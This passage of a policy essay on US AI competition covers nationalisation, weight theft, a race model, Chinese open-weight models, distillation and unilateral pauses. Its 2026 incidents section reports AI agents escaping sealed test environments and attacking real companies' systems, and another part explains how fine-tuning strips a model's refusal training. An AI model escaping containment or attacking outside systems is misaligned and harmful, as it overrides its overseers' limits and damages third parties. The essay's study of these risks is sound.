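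Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors from several countries. Allies that pay more get more of the technology and earlier access. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget, which weakens it as a precedent for a project that is supposed to win a race.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, but second for security and last for feasibility. The national project comes first only for security, and the private one only for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate. On misuse, he argues that a president would find it harder to abuse a system secretly if allied governments and companies had to know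 what the project was training.

Cost is another reason to share. Belfield expected a cluster for the largest training runs to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, so building one would put a company's future at risk. Anthropic has since signed infrastructure deals worth about $657 billion, so private money has lasted longer than this argument might suggest. The argument would be much stronger if investors withdrew.

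Belfield thinks full nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them for less would meet strong legal and political opposition. For decades, the American government has also had little interest or practice in running such large companies.

People were arguing about nationalisation in 2026. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, points out that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon, while AI companies face almost no regulation. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference from nuclear weapons is that hundreds of millions of people use frontier models for ordinary work,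 so a government that took over the developers would also have to run a huge consumer business or shut it down.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes government control and ownership of AI. Thierer observes that every major technological revolution has eventually led to calls for far-reaching political control, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

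Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Altman both want a larger role for the state, but neither mentions nationalisation. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, accuses both companies of seeking government intervention to escape copyright lawsuits and steady their finances.

Forethought tentatively opposes a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate power. There would be no rival with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and the project could keep its best model to itself without losing customers. It would also be more closely tied to the government than several companies would. Forethought has seen no plan with safeguards robust enough to solve the problem of concentrated power, although it calls the question very uncertain. Its objection is more persuasive than the one about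 speed, because a single project removes rivals by definition, while how much bureaucracy would slow it down is a guess.

### More places to steal a model from

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. If each of four developers has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 34%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same defences. When the leading developers are nearly level, a thief also gains almost as much by stealing from the worst-guarded company as from the best-guarded one, so one company's careful security does little to protect the American lead if another is careless.

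Forethought agrees that a single project would be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But it would also be a more valuable target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. In the example, merging helps only if the spies' chance of success stays below 34%. If the project grew larger than the separate companies combined, its extra staff and buildings could give spies more ways in. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a single secret programme, yet the Soviet Union had several spies connected with it.

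A better remedy may be to make several developers meet the same high standard. Belfield describes the research organisation RAND's five security levels. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A company needs level four or five to stop a determined state.

Reaching those security levels would change how researchers live and work. At many government facilities, staff work in windowless rooms without their phones, and security officers ask about their finances, drug habits and sex lives. People with close relatives in a hostile country may not be allowed in at all. American laboratories employ many researchers of Chinese origin and could lose some of the talent behind their lead if they applied this last rule.

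Belfield expects no company to meet the security standard alone, because it would lose staff to its rivals and fall behind them in research. Competition does work against security here, but the government could solve the problem by requiring all the developers to meet the standard together and helping them pay for it. The requirement would slow American research somewhat, but the developers could still compete.

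### A model of the race

Rivalry may also tempt developers to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

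The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The value of µ shows how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 5, a very capable team can be up to five points ahead of a weak one, while dropping every precaution gains only one point. If µ is 1, a team can make up for having no skill by dropping every precaution.

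Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance is worth ε*se*/µ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for no benefit, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives:

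*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if this is larger than 1

So when the result is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves their safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones take few. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by *e*, capped at 1, so a leader with a small margin takes few precautions. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *e* is 0.5.

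| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams never reduces the risk when teams' capabilities are either completely unknown or completely public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the risk if skill matters little but reduces it if skill matters a lot, because a larger group is more likely to include a very capable team that can win without taking risks.

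AI developers in 2026 were closest to the last row, because public rankings let them follow one another's models closely. With *n* teams, the margin between the best two is on average µ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Races with more teams are therefore usually closer. Close races are dangerous in this model, and that includes the small gaps between American developers that supporters of competition often cite as evidence of healthy rivalry.

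Merging the American developers might still not reduce the risk if it made the race with China more hostile. Suppose µ is 1 and all capabilities are public. The risk is 67% with five teams and an enmity of 0.5, and it would stay at 67% if one American and one Chinese project replaced them and enmity rose to 1. Forethought argues that centralising Western AI would probably intensify the race between the two countries.

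These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one prize, in which being safe benefits a team only by lowering the chance of disaster. Real developers sell a series of AI models, and a bank won't want one that leaks its data. Forethought suggests that rivals may also examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible. These incentives are strongest for problems that customers can see, and much weaker for faults that appear only in models a company uses internally or that harm people who aren't its customers.

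### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Daalder reports that after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic checked its own logs and found that its models had three times left a supposedly sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the systems of real companies. OpenAI then found evidence that more of its own agents had escaped.

The July attack also prompted a protest inside the industry. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". They were especially worried about AI systems that build their own successors without human involvement.

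The letter is some evidence of competitive pressure, because the signatories addressed the whole industry. If they had thought their own employer could safely slow down alone, they could have asked it to. They also know more than outsiders about how developers make decisions, and they had something to lose by annoying their managers. But worried people are more likely to sign such a letter, and employees can sincerely believe that rivals are forcing their company to hurry when its executives would have moved just as fast without rivals. How companies behave when they pause alone tests this pressure more directly.

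The incidents show that two of the three leading developers had models that could attack outside companies, and that their test environments failed to contain these models. Both developers discovered this only afterwards. The incidents also give reason to doubt that having several developers provides resilience, since two of them failed in much the same way within weeks.

The incidents don't show that competition caused them. A single national project could also build a faulty test environment, and it might take longer to notice the fault without other developers to compare itself to. Blaming competition would require evidence that a company knew about the weakness and left it unfixed to save time, or that developers under less pressure isolate their agents better.

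Competition even helped in one respect. Anthropic checked its logs because a rival had admitted to a problem, and then published what it found. A secret government project might have kept the first incident quiet, and then nobody would have known to look for the others.

### How the China argument protects large firms

Large technology companies have used rivalry with China as an argument against competition law since at least 2018. In April of that year, a news photographer took a picture of the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had brought to a Senate hearing. His prepared answer to any suggestion of breaking up Facebook was that it would strengthen Chinese firms. This is the national-champion defence, according to which a country needs a few very large companies to compete with foreign giants and should therefore leave them intact.

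The AI Now Institute traces the broader argument to the mid-2010s. It says people with ties to the industry have invoked the "AI arms race" to argue against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms aimed at technology companies, and an AI accountability bill. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both cited the race when they advised the White House on its AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

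The rivalry with China has been used to make two opposite arguments. It appears in Zuckerberg's notes as a defense of one company's size, while Sacks uses it to praise a market in which several companies keep overtaking one another. Both arguments include a demand that the government leave the leading companies alone.

AI Now thinks that companies mostly used the argument about a race with China to avoid rules until about 2023, and that it has since also helped them win subsidies, investment and favourable export policy. AI Now calls this support AI industrial policy. It began under President Biden, whose administration attached some conditions, such as security measures and the use of renewable energy. President Trump removed many of them. AI Now fears that the government will come to see the largest developers as too strategically important to fail, and would rescue them in a crisis.

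AI Now's own evidence shows that the industry's interests are more divided than this suggests. Export controls on chips protect American developers from Chinese rivals, but Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle lose some customers because of them, and both have complained. Nvidia has responded by encouraging other countries to build "sovereign AI", meaning their own AI systems on domestic soil, which would need a lot of Nvidia's chips.

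Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in November 2026 the US government was preparing to officially name more than two dozen companies "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. This was the next step in the White House's programme to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. Champions could get faster export licences, help with their foreign operations and federal financing. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, also says the purpose is to help the companies sell abroad.

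A list of two dozen companies doesn't create a monopoly, and none of the reported benefits is an exemption from antitrust law. But a start-up that is not on the list would have to compete abroad with companies the government helps finance. Officials who have promoted a company may also be reluctant to sue it later.

This conflict would be sharper if the government owned part of the companies. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes a bill Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that would make AI companies pay the government a 50% levy in shares. Trump has also shown interest in giving the public a stake, and his administration already holds shares in companies such as Intel and US Steel. Kalash warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a government could become an AI company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition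 authority at once. He recommends that a separate fund hold small stakes with limited voting rights, so that public ownership doesn't protect a company from antitrust enforcement.

The best reply to AI Now is that an argument can be self-serving and still correct. If compute decides who leads, breaking up a developer that owns a lot of it could help China. People who want to pool the country's chips in one project rely on the same advantage of size, so they can't simply dismiss the national-champion defence. They can still ask why a private company should get this protection without the public oversight that a national project would have.

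The defence is also much weaker against milder measures than against a break-up. The main bill in the 2022 package would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over competitors' products. A similar rule for cloud companies would let them keep all their chips, and it is hard to see how it would help Chinese developers.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the wider claim that America must give up safety rules to win. He says the claim depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead in AI lasts, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that being first without safeguards makes a country safer.

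Abiri's case against the first assumption is only partly convincing. He points out that the gap between American and Chinese test scores fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, but the lead measured in months has not shrunk in the same way. Each advance gave American developers only a temporary lead, but they kept making new advances. Abiri does show that permanently abandoning a rule is a lot to give up for an advantage that lasts a few months each time.

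On the second assumption, he cites research on environmental rules, including a review that found they generally have little effect on competitiveness. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. This may well be true of liability or disclosure rules for AI, but it is less relevant to a mandatory test before release, which delays a model for as long as the test takes.

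His third point is the most important for national security. If a capability spreads to other countries within months, a developer that rushes it out without safeguards soon gives it to America's adversaries too. Abiri expects the harm to come first from cyberattacks and disinformation, then from biological weapons, and eventually from AI that nobody can control. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, is a small example of American AI harming American interests with no foreign adversary involved.

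However, Abiri argues against deregulation, and one can reject deregulation and still want competition. The government could require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to meet the same safety standards and also stop them from merging.

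## Do open-weight models help or hurt the American position?

Safety standards and antitrust orders depend on someone controlling the product. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control, and no government can restore it. After the American order of June 2026, Anthropic could switch off two models overnight, but no order could delete Kimi K3.1 Pro from every computer that holds a copy.

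Open weights also weaken the developer's power over prices. Suppose it costs $2 in rented chips to produce a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the developer charges $10, another company can run the same model and charge $3. A licence can restore some of this power, as Moonshot AI's does with large companies that sell K3.1 Pro as a service. The developer also decides whether to publish the next version, so people can keep an old model forever but may still depend on the developer for a better one.

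### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said it was probably the best open-weight model. According to Lawfare, Moonshot admitted that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models.

American companies would soon be able to run K3, a nearly frontier Chinese model, on their own machines, and some officials wanted to stop them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the administration had considered several restrictions in 2025. One was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access unless the government granted a licence. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability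 for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of them had left by July 2026, and K3 renewed interest in restrictions.

On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says Microsoft shepherded the letter, but *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) credits Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

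OpenAI and Google added their names over the following weekend, according to Quartz (2026). A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

Most of the signatories would gain from cheaper models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the others buy models to build into their products. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, published by Foundation Capital, acknowledges that everyone in the dispute is self-interested, including the start-ups Foundation Capital backs. It adds that OpenAI gave up very little by signing.

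### Why Anthropic refused to sign

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He rejected accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good.

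Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent this. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but a ban wouldn't help much, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

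He proposed three other measures: tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he doubted their claims about safety and thought wide access might well help attackers more than defenders.

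Foundation Capital wrote that these proposals "amount to something close" to a ban. That is an exaggeration for most open models, which the tests would exempt, but it is more plausible for the strongest ones. A tester who knows that users can remove a model's safeguards has to judge the model without them. If two models were equally able to help design a virus, the closed one might pass because its developer blocks such requests, and the open one would fail. So the same rule would be harder on open models, because they carry an extra risk.

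The government did not ban Chinese models in the months that followed. In early August, the White House settled on a voluntary framework that lets companies submit closed models for review before release. The framework excludes open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains. By mid-October, officials had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

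### How far open models trail closed ones

Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index at its release. It ranked third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, had been about five points behind the best closed one. Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index, so these gaps aren't comparable with the 18-point gap in November.

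The UK AI Security Institute's July estimate puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones. That lag is close to the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so we can't tell how much of the lag comes from openness and how much from China's shortage of chips.

The lag also varies by skill. On 23 July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint test of K3's cyber abilities. K3 performed significantly below other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), although it ranked third on the general index. Officials who judged K3 by its general score would have overestimated the cyber threat it posed. Moonshot later left cybersecurity material out of K3.1 Pro's training, which probably kept the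 gap in cyber skills wider than it would otherwise have been.

The lag before open-weight models catch up limits what a careful American developer can achieve by keeping a model closed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models to find and repair security flaws. If attackers can download an equally capable model four to seven months later, the defenders have only that long to finish. That may be enough time for a web browser, whose makers can send out a repair within days, but it's much less likely to be enough for a power station with 20-year-old control software.

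### Who uses Chinese open models

In July 2026, Chinese models handled about 66% of the activity on the routing service OpenRouter, and American ones about 33%, according to Akimitsu. Taboga counted only the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and followed them over time.

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Tokens from the four developers' closed models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
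| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The American share hardly changed in the year after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but then fell sharply within six months. K3 came out four days before the last week in the table, so it can't explain most of the fall. The four developers' traffic almost tripled during those six months, but total traffic grew nearly eightfold.

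OpenRouter's data leaves out the developers' direct customers. It probably also exaggerates the Chinese share, because people who switch models easily are more likely than others to choose a cheap one. It also measures use in tokens, which favours models that produce more text. K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index's tests, around twice the median.

The four developers' share of spending would be much larger than their 23% share of tokens. A study of OpenRouter data from 2025, which Taboga cites, found average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held and all the other traffic went to open models, the four developers would receive about 70% of the money. The true figure is probably lower, because K3 costs far more than earlier open models.

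Even so, many American companies use Chinese models. Foundation Capital reports that the share of American firms' OpenRouter tokens going to Chinese open-weight models passed 60% in July, up from under 10% at the start of 2025. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and reportedly saved several million dollars. Such savings help American companies that build products with AI, but they take revenue from the developers that have to pay for the next frontier model.

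Chinese models also bring security risks. The security firm CrowdStrike tested how DeepSeek-R1 writes code when prompts mention topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that the model was then up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. A company can keep its data away from China by running an open model on its own servers, but it can't remove a flaw in the weights if it doesn't know the flaw is there.

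### How investors reacted

One might expect investors to notice if open Chinese models were about to ruin the leading American developers. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared price changes around the releases of R1 and K3.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
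| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax (Chinese developer) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Chinese developer) | no data | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors took this as a sign that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, but it used so many tokens that running the whole Intelligence Index on it cost $2,437, only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors therefore learned of a new supplier from K3's release, but not of a much cheaper way to make AI.

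That was worst for Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had little else to sell. Futures linked to the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet listed, fell by 5.0% and 1.8%. These contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, so their prices may not be very reliable. Taboga thinks American developers are better protected because customers pay for a whole service, with software, fast servers, support and a company that is legally responsible. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it lacked computing capacity.

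Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these price changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, chip shares were also already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Moonshot had released a strong model in K3 but had only promised to publish its weights, so the July figures can't show how much the openness itself mattered.

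### Does openness make AI safer?

The letter's signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that closed models aren't safe by default either, because people can break into or misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They say open weights let researchers everywhere look for faults and develop safeguards, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'.

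Hugging Face investigated a break-in in the summer of 2026. The American frontier models it tried refused parts of the analysis because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Foundation Capital, the company ended up running an open Chinese model on its own computers.

The same freedom lets an attacker remove a model's safeguards. In the later rounds of training, a developer teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who has the weights can undo this by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies.

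The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which runs most of the internet. The comparison works well for competition but less well for safety. A programmer can read software line by line, find a fault and send a fix to everybody who installs updates, but nobody can read trillions of parameters this way, and the published weights don't show what data the developer trained the model on. An attacker who has a dangerous model will also ignore the safer update.

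Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the field. Defenders can repair much software quickly once they know about a flaw. But in biology, Amodei's example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. This difference is a reason to test each strong model for specific dangers instead of judging all open models at once. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes requiring a model to pass such tests before anyone could offer it on the American market.

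A Chinese company can post its weights online without U.S. government approval, and a criminal can download them without entering the American market. Amodei accepts that testing would therefore have to be global and include China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because that is in its interest too.

### Is distillation theft?

American officials accused Moonshot of building K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but covert distillation on an industrial scale unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The letter's signatories similarly defended distillation as a widely used technique and said that targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful copying. Amodei agreed with this part of the letter.

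Both sides accept that a developer may distil its own large model into a cheaper one, and that a start-up may distil another company's model with permission. The dispute is about companies that use false identities or hidden connections to collect a model's answers on a huge scale, against the terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for about 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. By September it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

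VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in its architecture and denies that distillation produced them. Taboga notes that the company has neither confirmed nor denied using such data in K3's training, and calls the accusations "contested and unadjudicated". The number of exchanges doesn't show whether Moonshot used the answers to train K3.

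Taboga also doubts that copying a model's answers is enough to reproduce the model. Suppose a distilled model, which is trained to imitate a teacher model, has a 1% chance at each step of a task of doing something the teacher would not. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The teacher learned by trial and error how to recover from its own mistakes, but the distilled model has seen few examples of such recoveries. It may therefore do better on short tests than on long tasks.

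American developers have good reason to complain about fake accounts. Their claim to own what others learn from a model's answers is weaker, since they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing and face copyright lawsuits over it. They also forbid customers to use the answers to train a competing model. Foundation Capital points out that an American start-up therefore often has a clearer legal right to learn from a model built in Beijing than from one built in San Francisco. If Moonshot did copy from Claude, it gave Anthropic's American competitors some of what it copied when it published K3.

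### Should American developers publish more?

The letter's signatories think people will judge American leadership by how widely the country's AI spreads rather than by one frontier model. Chinese developers can offer a poorer country a model that it can run on its own hardware, adapt to its own language and keep if it falls out with Washington. However good a closed American model is, the country could lose access to it in such a dispute.

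American companies have published some open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, but none at the frontier. Foundation Capital attributes this to incentives. A model is an American developer's main source of income, and once the weights are public, anyone can sell access to it. Chinese developers earn much less from selling access at home, and many Western companies won't buy from them directly, so they lose less by publishing. Foundation Capital suggests that the government spend $10 billion a year for five years on ten open-model projects at universities. The projects might produce useful models, but Foundation Capital admits that $1 billion a year for each wouldn't pay for a frontier model.

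Publishing the best American model would help China, because Chinese developers could download it the same day and the American lead for that model would fall from months to zero. But American developers could instead publish a model about as good as K3.1 Pro. That would give foreign customers an American alternative and, provided that tests found no unusual danger in the model, would give China little that it doesn't already have. The leading American developers already have better models, so the main obstacle is losing sales to customers who don't need anything stronger.

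Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best models either. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that Beijing was considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. These reports are second-hand, however, and Moonshot published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro after he wrote. In July 2026, Xi Jinping was also making much the same case for openness as the American signatories (Fortune, 2026).

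American chip rules could also slow the supply of Chinese open-weight models. The Business Times reports that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027. American companies that rely on Kimi could keep using the copies they have, but they would need another source for better models. If no American developer had published a comparable model by then, many of these companies would have to go back to the few that sell closed models.

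## What happens when one company holds back alone?

A developer that keeps its model weights private decides how fast to train its next model, when to release it, who may buy it and what customers may do with it. Holding back on any of these without a promise that rivals will follow is unilateral restraint, and the consequences depend on which kind the company chooses.

| What the company does | The company | Its American rivals | China |
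|---|---|---|---|
| Delays a release | loses sales, but can use the model in its own research | win some of its customers | can't distil the model yet |
| Limits who gets a model | loses most buyers of that model | can sell a similar model to everyone else | has few ways to distil the model |
| Slows training | falls behind in capability | gain customers and researchers | catches up with this company |
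| Refuses a use or a customer | loses contracts | can take the contracts over | gains if the customer ends up with worse AI |

Delaying a release damages the American lead less than slowing training, which leaves the company without a better model to use. During a delay, the company can still use the new model to write code and run experiments, while Chinese developers can't collect its answers.

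### A six-month delay by one of three equals

Suppose three American developers have equally capable models, the best Chinese model is seven months behind them, and each American company earns $2.5 billion a month. Company A, one of the three, delays both the training and the release of its next model by six months. The other two carry on as before.

At the end of the delay, A is six months behind its two American rivals and only one month ahead of the best Chinese model. The American lead is still seven months because the other two companies did not delay, and Chinese developers can keep distilling those companies' models. If A loses 10% of its remaining customers each month, it earns $11.7 billion over the half-year instead of $15 billion and ends with 53% of its original customers. Most of the customers it loses go to the other two companies, so American AI revenue hardly changes.

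If company A holds back alone, it bears nearly all the losses, and the public gets little protection because two other companies soon sell whatever A withholds. The main benefit is that A's own models can't cause accidents or attract thieves until A builds them.

If A starts out ahead, however, its delay shortens the American lead by the length of the delay or by A's lead over its closest American rival, whichever is shorter. If A is two months ahead, a six-month delay shortens the American lead by two months. This is a fair argument for competition, because when several American developers are level, the country loses very little if one of them is careful.

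The 10% figure is invented, and many business customers have contracts that keep them from leaving so quickly. Customers may also return when A catches up, but the loss of researchers could last longer because they would be helping a rival stay ahead.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of vetted organisations because of the model's hacking skills, giving up sales to everyone else. In June, Amodei called the model perhaps the most emblematic evidence of AI's power and risks. He thought such models could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security.

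Anthropic later won most of those sales back by releasing its newer models in two forms, Fable for any subscriber and Mythos for approved customers. This kind of restraint probably costs a company the least revenue, since ordinary customers rarely need to break into computers. It should also hamper distillation, because a distiller who relies on thousands of fake accounts would have to get each one approved. It does not protect against theft of the weights.

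OpenAI gave up a whole product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October. It halted the rollout on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Google released its four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and led the Intelligence Index for a time, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By late November OpenAI was back in second place. This looks much like the example, since another American company filled the gap and the company that held back was soon close to the top again. But Google might have taken the lead anyway, since it must have started work on those models long before OpenAI shelved its own.

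### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. The company explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

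The first half of Anthropic's reasoning is sound. In the example, A's delay doesn't make the other two companies more careful, and they set the pace while A waits. A company that falls behind also has less money for its next model and less say when governments ask the leading developers for advice. Lost sales are particularly risky for Anthropic because it can't cancel most of its infrastructure commitments.

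Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If three developers are level and all follow this rule, none will pause, however dangerous their models become. theaimonitor concludes in *The Voluntary Brake* that a hard stop controlled by the company itself becomes negotiable once rivals' behaviour counts as a reason to continue. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, partly blames the companies. He thinks they might have avoided the race if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

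### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the first pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment where OpenAI was testing it, and that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

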